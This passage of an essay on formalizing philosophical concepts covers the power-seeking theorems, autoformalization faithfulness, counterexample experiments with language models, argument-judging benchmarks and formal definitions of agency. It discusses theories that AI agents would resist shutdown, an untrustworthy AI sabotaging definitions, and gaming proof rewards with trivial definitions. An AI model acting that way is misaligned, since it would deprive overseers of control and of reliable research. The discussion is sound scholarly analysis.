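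Translating an existing text into Lean takes judgment too, even when the text is a law. Horowitz (2026), in *Counting by the Book*, formalized Alaska's rules for ranked-choice elections in Lean and verified a program that counts votes by them. She writes that the match between her definitions and the statute "cannot be proved; it can only be judged by a reader". One voter in 2022 ranked Nick Begich first, second and third, and Sarah Palin fourth. Under Alaska's rules, officials must disregard repeated rankings of the same candidate and stop counting a ballot that skips two rankings in a row. The rules don't specify whether a disregarded ranking counts as skipped. On Horowitz's reading, the vote goes to Palin once Begich is eliminated. A second program, which reproduces the published results, counts it for nobody. Lean could certify either program against the reading of the rules that the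 program follows. The two programs treated 75 ballot records differently across 115 contests, though the same candidates won.

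## Definitions chosen because theorems can be proved about them

When a concept has several candidate definitions, researchers tend to study the one they can prove things about, whether or not it is the most faithful. The standard model of knowledge is an old example. In the models of Aumann and of Halpern and Moses, a person knows an event if it holds in every state they cannot rule out. If one event implies another, the second holds in every state where the first does, so anyone who knows the first also knows the second. People in these models therefore know every logical consequence of what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience. For example, anyone who knew the rules of chess would also know whether White can force a win, which nobody has yet worked out.

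Nobody thinks people are like this, but theorists kept the assumption, partly because it follows from defining knowledge by sets of states. They could not drop it without changing that definition, which also makes the proofs about common knowledge short. In the 1980s Ronald Fagin and Halpern proposed an alternative that gives each person a list of sentences they are aware of. A person explicitly knows a sentence only if it follows from their information and is on the list. A chess player can then know the rules without knowing how a perfect game would end. But the list can contain any sentences, so without added rules about it, almost nothing follows from the fact that someone knows something.

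Assuming that people reason perfectly undermines some conclusions more than others. Halpern and Moses wanted to show that unreliable messages can't guarantee a coordinated attack. If generals who reason perfectly can't guarantee one, ordinary generals can't either. The assumption is a bigger problem for the theorem that people would never trade purely to speculate, because that theorem is about what people will do, and real traders don't work out everything that follows from a rival's offer.

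A large number of theorems about a definition is therefore weak evidence that the definition is faithful. If tractability and faithfulness were unrelated, the theorems would show only that the definition was tractable. The two may even be negatively related, since simplifying a concept often makes it easier to reason about but less accurate. Carnap could answer that theorems are part of what makes an explication fruitful. That answer is fair when the theorems explain something people had already noticed, as Halpern and Moses explained the generals' problem, but less fair when they only describe the formalism.

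### A definition of power

Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final form published 2021) gives a formal version of this thesis, which is called instrumental convergence.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function R gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible. Let V*(s, γ) be the total that an optimal policy collects starting from state s. The power of s is then

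POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front converts a total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In words, a state has power to the extent that an agent starting there could do well whatever its goal happened to be.

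The definition has a philosophical motive as well as a mathematical one, since one established view holds that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner writes POWER in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary concept, much as Pinder recommends keeping both the exact concept and the vague one.

Turner's explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives a small example in which an agent can either take some candy and stay with it forever, or wait. If it waits, it then chooses between chocolate and a hug, and stays with its choice forever. Each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If the agent cares enough about the future, only the three end states matter. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting. Waiting is therefore optimal for two-thirds of reward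 functions.

Waiting also leads to more POWER. Taking the candy leaves the agent no further choice, so its average future reward is 1/2. After waiting, the agent gets the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. It is a coincidence that this equals the share of reward functions for which waiting is optimal. But an agent that cares only about the next step compares the candy with the waiting state, and each is optimal for half of the reward functions.

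The two-thirds figure depends on drawing rewards at random in this way. The published theorems avoid this dependence by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements. Suppose candy is worth 5, chocolate 1 and a hug 0, so taking the candy is optimal. These numbers can be assigned to the three end states in six ways, and in four of them the 5 goes to an end state reached by waiting. Turner and colleagues prove that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, and some further conditions hold, then at least as many rearrangements favor the first action as the second.

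The result looks alarming when one of the end states is shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive can lead to thousands of others, so staying alive is optimal under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

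### Whether the theorems are about power

The formal concept, POWER, does not always predict even what optimal agents do. Turner's explainer describes an agent that can go straight to a dead end or keep one more choice open. Under one distribution of rewards, the dead end is the better option for about 91% of reward functions. Keeping the choice open can still have more POWER, because POWER is an average, and a few reward functions for which the extra choice adds a lot can outweigh many for which the dead end is slightly better. Turner acknowledged in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that one early result linking POWER to optimal behavior was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same variable.

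A bigger problem is the focus on optimal policies. They are easier to reason about than merely competent ones because the reward function determines what they do, so nobody has to describe how the agent learned. But real AI systems get their behavior from training, in which reward is a signal for adjusting the system and not necessarily a goal the system acquires. Turner later adopted this view, and in 2023 he added a note to the explainer that calls it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He no longer thought the definitions described the systems he was worried about.

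Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorems would not support the fear of AI systems even if trained systems were optimal, because that fear requires many agents to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Money helps with most people's goals, but most people would not rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. An agent with high POWER is only well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales. Turner and colleagues had written that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. As with Harsanyi's utilities and well-being, a correct theorem about POWER may not be about the kind of power people were arguing over.

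In one example, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Listing ten flavors of candy as separate end states has the same effect in the candy example. Ten of the twelve end states are then candy, so five-sixths of reward functions favor candy.

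Thorstad concludes that AI systems would either go to Dreamland, which makes the danger easy to fix, or recognize that its states are much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behavior. A defender could count only states that differ in ways that matter, but would then have to judge what agents are likely to care about, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need no such judgment.

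Thorstad also doubts that rearranged reward functions reveal much about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more rearrangements that favor crime, but none of this makes it likely that he could have become a criminal. This argument is convincing for an agent that has learned roughly what people value. The two sides disagree partly about whether advanced AI systems will learn this, and the theorems can't settle the question because they don't model learning.

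Another formalization of the same thesis gives a weaker result. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies standard decision theory to an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds that such an agent is biased toward keeping its desires and toward choices that leave less to chance. The result for seeking power is less clear, because more plans begin by acquiring options than by giving them up, but the plans that acquire options also tend to be less predictable. Gallow has "no idea" which bias will be stronger in a particular decision. If researchers had adopted his framework first, they might have regarded instrumental convergence as an open question instead of something shown mathematically.

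Later work has defended, or at least extended, the theorems. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney uses a more abstract framework and concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much. Turner's own later work dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 to goals that an agent learns in training, and argued that such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Williamson thinks models should improve this way, with each one relaxing an assumption of the last.

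But *The Veto Variable* observes that researchers have established power-seeking "in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible", and leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems treat shutdown as a loss. The theorems support the modest conclusion that keeping options open is useful for many goals, and that an agent can do this without a human-like craving for power. The further conclusion that AI systems would take power from people still depends on informal argument.

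### Why AI could make the selection stronger

A person who spends months on a definition can try only a few alternatives, and usually cares whether the definition captures the intended concept. An AI system could generate thousands of definitions and keep those that lead to theorems. A proof assistant can also check proofs automatically, which makes them easy to reward. If developers train a system on that reward, they will get more proofs, but the reward does not favor definitions that capture the intended concept.

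Suppose developers reward a system for proving theorems about deception, and it defines deceiving people as making them believe a contradiction. One of Sakama and colleagues' axioms is that nobody believes a contradiction, so it follows immediately that nobody deceives anyone. Lean would accept the proof. A reader would notice this trick, but a similar one might be much harder to find in a definition that was several pages long and depended on dozens of others.

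Checkable proofs are also a reason for optimism. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, Carlsmith argues that people can automate work more safely when they can evaluate the results. He distinguishes research that people can test by experiment or formal methods from "conceptual research", which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He counts philosophy, futurism and some political debate as conceptual, and thinks people have evaluated such work poorly, because disagreements about it last so long.

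The difference matters most if an AI system is secretly working against its developers. A correct proof is still correct if an untrustworthy system wrote it, but a clever philosophical argument from that system might be sabotage. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating the checkable research first and using it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest, such as testing how well AI systems can help people judge arguments.

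A footnote in the essay puts an important part of formal philosophy on the less safe side of this division, though the field as a whole seems to belong on the safer side. Carlsmith notes that much of the value of formal alignment research is supposed to come from capturing an intuitive concept in exact terms. He classes that part as conceptual research because formal methods can't be used to check whether the concept has been captured. If he is right, checking every proof would not make an untrustworthy system's work safe to use. The system could sabotage the definitions, and the correct proofs would make readers less likely to check them.

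### How often formal statements miss their target

Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a language such as Lean, gives some idea of how often this goes wrong. It should be easier than formalizing philosophy, because mathematicians mostly agree about what the original text means. A formal statement compiles if Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it may still differ in meaning from the original text.

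*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested several systems on 227 statements. The best, an AI agent, produced Lean code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements but was also faithful for only 57.7%. It produced more faithful statements than any single-attempt system, but it also had the largest gap between the two rates. Models built mainly to prove theorems did worst, with 4.6% to 6.2% faithful, partly because they kept writing proofs when told to write only a statement.

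One of the agent's errors came from a convention in Lean's mathematical library. The library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as zero, which is convenient for writing proofs because the operation always has a result. The agent translated a statement about groups of matrices and left out the condition that the matrices be invertible. Under the library's convention, the set containing only the zero matrix then met all the stated conditions, but it lacks the identity matrix that every such group contains, so the translated statement was false.

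A literal translation into formal language is sometimes unfaithful. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Mathematicians assume the set is nonempty, but a faithful formalization has to state this condition, because the empty set is also compact and a function on it has no maximum. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's formalizations changed the meaning of the original statement. These errors can spread because other proofs can rely on a faulty theorem once it is in a shared library.

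People make such mistakes too. miniF2F and ProofNet are widely used collections of mathematical problems with Lean translations. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in a version of ProofNet. Researchers had been using these collections to measure how well AI systems prove theorems, even though many of the formal statements were not the intended ones.

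Even experts can misjudge whether a formal statement is faithful to the informal one. For *ReForm* (2025), specialists in mathematics and Lean built a test set called ConsistencyCheck from 859 pairs of informal and formal statements in those two collections. Two experts independently judged each pair. *Fyan* (2026) later used 300 of the pairs to compare two automated judges, one that matched the statements piece by piece and one that gave a direct verdict. The judges disagreed on 67 pairs. By the experts' labels, the direct judge was right on 45 and the piecewise judge on 22. After a recheck of the labels, the piecewise judge was right on 43 and the direct judge on 24. The recheck therefore changed at least 21 of the 67 labels and reversed the conclusion about which judge did better on the disputed pairs.

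Disputed pairs are harder than average, so this doesn't mean that a third of all the expert labels were wrong. But a reliable judge is most needed for these pairs. An AI system trained on the original labels, or on the verdicts of a judge that matched them, would have learned some of the experts' mistakes.

Definitions have received less attention than theorems. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier measures of faithfulness did not cover definitions, and includes them in a new test. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, go further and match individual phrases across whole theories, with 4,982 links in 460 items. Where a text allows more than one reading, they write down the assumptions that select one. Philosophers would need to do the same, but would often disagree about which assumptions to write down.

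### Safeguards

*FaithformBench* (2026) separates three kinds of translation failure: turning a valid step of reasoning into a false statement, turning an invalid step into a true one, and changing the meaning in some other way. A proof assistant can help expose the first two, because people can compare the truth of the formal statement with what they know about the original. The second is a particular danger in philosophy, because if a system repaired a bad argument while formalizing it and didn't report the change, the philosopher would get credit for a proof of something else.

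A prover can also help to find faults if nobody rewards it simply for proving statements. The team that corrected ProofNet read all the statements, then ran an AI prover on them and checked whether any of its proofs exploited a flaw in the wording. The team also searched for counterexamples and for contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. It treated a surprisingly easy proof as a reason to check the statement again.

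*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a rule into formal language, back into English and then into formal language again, and tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. The method is useful in philosophy because it needs no correct answer to compare with, but it can miss a misreading that the system makes consistently.

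The simplest safeguard for a new definition is to choose test cases before anyone looks for theorems. For power, one test might have been that splitting a state into many nearly identical copies should not make it more attractive. The candy example would have shown in a few lines that the definition fails this test, before anyone drew conclusions about shutdown. People with no stake in the definition should choose the cases and keep some secret from the system that writes it.

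One system could also write the definitions and another prove the theorems. The first would be rewarded only on the test cases, and the second could not change the definitions to make its work easier. This would remove the direct incentive to choose a convenient definition, but both systems would still have habits learned from the same mathematical literature, where tractable definitions are over-represented.

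The prover could then start by showing that a definition classifies familiar examples correctly. For a definition of deception, it would prove that a standard confidence trick counts and that an honest mistake doesn't. The definition that made deception impossible would fail the first of these tests. This lets Lean check part of a definition's faithfulness, although people still have to choose the examples and describe them correctly in the formal language.

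A failed test should not always rule a definition out. Any sensible list of test cases for a definition of knowledge would include a chess player who knows the rules but not whether White can force a win. The standard model fails that case, but rejecting it for that reason would have meant giving up Aumann's theorem and the explanation of the coordinated attack. It would be better to publish the failed cases with the definition, so anyone using a theorem can check whether its conclusion depends on them.

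## Experiments on AI definitions, counterexamples and arguments

To expose a bad definition with test cases, someone has to think of good cases. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) measured how well language models think of such cases and how well they repair a definition that fails.

### Twenty definitions under repair

In the game, a pastime of philosophy graduate students, one person defines a concept, another looks for a case the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs it. For the experiment, Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions of 20 everyday concepts, ten nouns such as "friend" and ten verbs such as "to lie". One copy of a model then described a concrete case that the definition misclassified, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated. The instructions for revising ruled out switching to a different concept, making the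 definition trivial or merely listing exceptions.

Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds, six times per concept, for a total of 1,200 cycles. Another set of chains ran for 50 rounds each, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash chosen at random for each step, for a total of 6,000 cycles. The models were given every earlier round in half the chains and only the current definition in the other half. Including the earlier rounds made almost no difference.

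One chain started from "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a professional poker player who is stressed and not enjoying the game. Poker is still a game, so the definition was too narrow, and all five human raters agreed. A model then revised the definition. The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the new definition supposedly excluded by mistake. Opus, which also served as a judge, accepted this counterexample, writing that developmental psychologists and game theorists count such play as a game. Four of the five human raters rejected it because they didn't think make-believe without rules was a game.

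The procedure still requires a repair. If a model widens the definition to include make-believe, most of the raters would say the definition has become worse. A long series of such repairs could gradually change the subject, which the instructions forbid doing in one step.

The raters were Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy. They judged 60 counterexamples from the first few rounds of Opus's chains without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32%, and Opus accepted 60%. Five people judged each counterexample, so there are 300 pairs of verdicts, and the published figures imply this breakdown:

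| | Human rater accepted | Human rater rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 |

A human rater agreed with 90% of Opus 4.5's rejections of counterexamples, but with only 47% of its acceptances. This matters for Strohmaier's plan to have AI agents test formalizations against counterexamples in large numbers. Out of 1,000 counterexamples like these, Opus would keep 600. A typical rater would accept about 280 of those, plus about 40 of the 400 that Opus rejected. A model like this is a decent filter for bad counterexamples, but people would still have to check the ones it keeps.

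The human raters also disagreed a good deal with each other. For example, one definition of "accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters thought this refuted the definition, one thought the mother was making an accusation, and one found the definition ambiguous. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for pairs of human raters and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority.

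That comparison favors Opus, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's. Kappa averaged 0.33 between Opus and individual raters, and 0.27 between pairs of people. Raw agreement was slightly lower for Opus, at 64% with an individual rater compared with 68% between two people. Opus was much more lenient than the philosophers, but its judgments about which counterexamples were better were not clearly more unusual than theirs.

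### What fifty rounds of patching did

Over 50 rounds in the mixed chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus rated the definitions slightly more accurate after two rounds and then saw no further improvement. It accepted 48% of the counterexamples at the start and 9% at the end. Because rated accuracy stopped rising so early, it seems more likely that the models could no longer find the remaining faults than that the definitions had become nearly right.

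Across all the mixed chains, Opus accepted 21% of the counterexamples. So roughly four in five repairs responded to a problem that did not exist, even by the standard of a lenient judge. This resembles the overfitting that Williamson warns about. Some repairs also undid others. In Opus's own chains, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know a lot, appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds.

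The accuracy ratings are the weakest part of the evidence because they come from Opus alone. The human raters judged only counterexamples from early rounds, not whole definitions. Drucker and Mahowald also did not have people play the game under the same conditions. They point out that philosophers improve their definitions over decades, but people who had to produce 50 repairs in a row might also end up with a 95-word definition.

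More importantly for new frameworks, the Counterexample Game tests only whether a model can patch a definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, just overlapping resemblances. In 1978, Bernard Suits defended a definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, as golfers do when they use clubs to get a ball into a hole. He proposed this instead of starting with fun and adding exceptions. A model in the Counterexample Game was free to attempt a new approach like his, but the procedure didn't encourage it, since each step required a revision that dealt with one case.

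The definitions were also in ordinary English, so nobody could prove anything from them, and the experiment did not test their fruitfulness. It also did not test the models of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already old when the study appeared, and better models may well find better counterexamples. Opus 4.5 alone had 36% of its counterexamples accepted, a higher rate than the mixture of models, but it was judging its own work.

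### Judging arguments

Philosophers rarely settle their disputes, but they often agree about whether a particular argument is good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this observation. The test covers questions that have no accepted method of resolution but on which people can make progress by arguing, such as whether a formalization faithfully represents an intuitive concept.

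Each item in the LMCA test pairs a short text with a criticism of it. One text is meant to refute the view that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be the case. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and three raters gave the objection overall scores between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critic locates the hidden "ought" in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this objection between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first objection 0.9.

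The raters followed a written rubric. They scored each criticism on several measures, including how central the criticized point was to the text, how successfully the criticism attacked that point, how much of the criticism was correct and how clear it was. They then gave an overall score. A short item took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. The rating page did not show who had written a criticism, though the raters could often recognize a language model's style.

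LMCA is now the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, developed with Anthropic. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests:

| Test | What it measures | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Agreement with expert ratings of 1,461 arguments | 60% | about 85 |
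| ACCoRD | Consistency of a model's stated probabilities and preferences | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Correct answers to 407 questions in decision theory | 20% | about 100 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Its ceiling is below 100 because the experts' ratings are noisy. Weighting the three ceilings gives 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91 for the whole index. On August 10, 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 5 at 73.6, give or take 2.1, where 0 corresponds to guessing. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate around August 2027.

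Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions right on the decision theory test, whose subject is the closest to formal philosophy. Guessing gets 40%, according to Epoch AI. The questions concern situations in which others can predict an agent's choice, or in which copies of the agent face the same choice. The full set has another 130 questions about which choices a model favors in disputed cases, but the index leaves them out because they have no objectively correct answers. The score therefore doesn't cover the choice between rival theories.

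ACCoRD has a similar limit. A model fails an item if, for example, it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Frequent failures show poor reasoning, but a model that never fails may still be consistently wrong.

### Whose judgment the index measures

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA, and many have no other rater. To find out how much this matters, four to six people separately rated 52 criticisms and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. They were told to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed.

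Cooper and colleagues (2025) report their results on an error scale where 0 means perfect agreement with the group's final average. Cooper's first ratings were off by 0.12 on average, and by 0.08 after she double-checked them. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was off by 0.17. These figures somewhat exaggerate the human advantage because the final average includes the raters' own scores.

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text, and discussion resolved nearly all of them. Raters could agree on the strength of a criticism even when they disagreed about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, including one about how compelling an intuitive example was. People usually test definitions with intuitive examples, so judgments about definitions may be less stable than the average for this dataset.

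The main raters work together, and the discussion gave them shared reasons, so their agreement is not independent. The 2025 paper acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results. An AI system that matched these ratings perfectly would have learned what a small group of researchers in decision theory and AI safety consider a good argument. Philosophers in general may have similar standards, but the score does not show whether they do.

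There is also a large gap between judging an argument and proposing a framework. A judge in LMCA is given both the text and the criticism, whereas Aumann had to think of using partitions before anyone could judge the idea. Cooper and colleagues have a way to score arguments that models write, in which one model adds a new criticism of a text and another rates it after seeing the rubric and some human ratings. They hope to add this to the index, but it would still measure criticism of other people's positions.

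Better judges could still help to produce frameworks, because a system could generate thousands and keep the ones the judge rated highest. But it would also keep frameworks that the judge overrated. Cooper and colleagues collected model-written criticisms that their best AI judges rated highly, and some of those ratings turned out to be mistakes.

### A competition for AI-written philosophy

Goodsell and Thornley (2026), in *AI Philosophy Competition*, announced an open competition for complete, original essays on any philosophical topic, generated mostly by AI with some human guidance allowed. Entrants could submit up to three essays and had to explain how they produced them. The deadline was October 31, 2026, and the organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The prize money is $6,000 for the top three essays and $5,000 for creative methods. The judges include David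 Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Branden Fitelson and Christian Tarsney.

Autonomous AI agents may enter if a person gives their own name and handles the correspondence. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) reports that an agent called Clips wrote to him because it had an essay ready but was having trouble meeting this rule.

Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) says that the panel leans toward technical areas of philosophy, where language models might do better. This is a fair worry if the competition is meant to test philosophy as a whole, but the lean is helpful for anyone interested in formal frameworks. Panelists Greaves and Tarsney, for instance, have both written about whether a theorem captures the concept it is meant to capture.

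A prize-winning essay would show that a person and an AI system can together produce work that good philosophers admire. It would be harder to tell how much the system contributed, even with the reports on method, or how many failed attempts came first. The judges also know that every entry is mostly AI-written, and they have no human essays for comparison. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) lists the competition among efforts to test and measure AI's capacity for philosophical research, along with a study of AI's philosophical skills that Daily Nous covered on September 25.

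### A blind comparison of formal definitions

A more direct experiment would have people and AI systems formalize the same concept, then score the results on cases fixed in advance. Betrayal would be a suitable concept because people use the word confidently, it has no standard formal definition for a model to recall, and it raises puzzles, such as whether an employee who reports a crime at work betrays her colleagues.

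Philosophers who take no other part in the experiment would write the cases before anyone proposes a definition. Five raters were too few to settle many items in the Counterexample Game, so perhaps fifty people should judge each case, and only cases on which at least 80% agree should count toward the score. If 200 cases pass, the organizers could publish 50 and keep 150 secret.

The secret cases matter most for AI systems, which can produce definitions in bulk. A system could write 1,000 definitions, each of which classifies 70% of cases correctly, and submit the one that does best on the 50 public cases. If the definitions make their mistakes independently, the winner will typically get 44 or 45 of the 50 right, or about 90%, by luck. On the secret cases it would score around 70%. With 150 cases, the margin of error for a definition that scores 80% is about plus or minus six points, so small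 differences between two entries would mean little.

Twenty human teams working without AI and twenty AI systems working without human help would be enough for a first attempt. Each would submit a definition, its axioms and a guide to applying it, within a length limit short enough to rule out long lists of exceptions. All should be free to choose their own basic notions. Half of the AI systems could patch a given definition while the other half started from nothing, which would allow a comparison that was not possible in the Counterexample Game.

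Someone then has to encode each case in the terms of each definition. Formal translations often go wrong even in mathematics, and an encoder who knows that people regard a case as betrayal might unconsciously describe it so that the definition gives the right answer. The encoders should therefore see neither the verdicts nor the names of the authors. Two encoders working separately on every secret case for all forty definitions would produce 12,000 encodings. AI systems would probably have to do most of this, with people checking a random sample.

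Philosophers would also read the entries, because a definition can classify every case correctly and still explain nothing. They could say whether the definition helps them understand why people disagree about the employee who reports a crime, which is close to what Strawson wanted from a solution, and whether any of its theorems surprised them. They should not know who wrote each entry. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophers denied in interviews that AI had any philosophical standing but credited it with originality in blind ratings. An editor would have to rewrite all the entries in one notation and one plain style, and the readers would guess at the end who wrote each one. If they guessed much better than chance, their ratings would not have been blind.

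The organizers should report the best entry on each side as well as the average, since a field needs only one good framework. To avoid rewarding luck, they would choose each side's best entry by its public score and then judge it on the secret cases. The other entrants could then have a month to attack the leading definitions with new counterexamples. The organizers would need to score these results separately, because the attackers would choose cases that suit them.

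## Use in research: formal definitions of agency

Agency, unlike betrayal, already has several competing formal definitions, so an AI system that proposed another would have to improve on them. Researchers have wanted a good definition for decades. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings wrote that the word "agent" "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes this remark.

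### Agents and devices

Most of the formal definitions start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett held that ascribing goals to something is justified when it helps predict the thing's behavior. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics is the better guide. With a program that plays go, it is much easier to predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win than by working through its millions of numerical settings.

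Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then works out how probable those outputs would be under two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An agent description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. For an observer who starts at even odds,

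P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the outputs averaged over the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions.

Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the device rules determined each move from the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one for a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to one for an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because simple rules about walls rarely lead there.

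On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. This counted as an agent's behavior only if the agent descriptions allowed for a change of mind. Otherwise, it was better explained as the behavior of a device. Because the result depends on which descriptions the observer considers, Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative. They left open how well it matches human judgments.

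### Systems that would adapt

A method like this is based only on what a system actually does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and so do just what something would do if it wanted to stop the water. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to them, but the rock does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

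They formalize this with causal models, which consist of variables, arrows and equations that define how each variable depends on others and what would follow if one were changed. To each ordinary variable they add a *mechanism variable*, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their main example, a mouse on the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse's utility U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The arrows run D → X → U. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

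If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Its best choice changes with either number:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |

Someone who didn't know that the mouse was an agent could discover it in three steps.

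1. Find the arrows. The experimenter changes one variable while holding all the others fixed, and draws an arrow to any variable that responds. Changing q changes the mouse's decision rule, and so does changing p, so both mechanisms have arrows to the decision rule.
2. Find out which of these arrows concern something the mouse wants for its own sake. The test is to cut a variable off from everything it affects. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, so the mouse's response to q can't depend on any later effect. That response would disappear if the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went. An arrow that passes both tests is *terminal*. The arrow from p fails the first test, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position had no effect on getting the cheese.
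3. Label the variables. If a variable's mechanism receives a terminal arrow, the variable is a decision. If its mechanism sends one, the variable is a utility. Terminal arrows also show which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent. Here D is a decision, U is a utility and X is neither.

This works only if the mouse knows about the changes. One way to ensure that is to put it in the same situation repeatedly until its habits settle, and only then record its decision rule.

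Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to every change. They also show how the procedure can fail. If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, it counts them as a single agent. If someone's choice affects only another person's payoff, it doesn't identify that choice as a decision.

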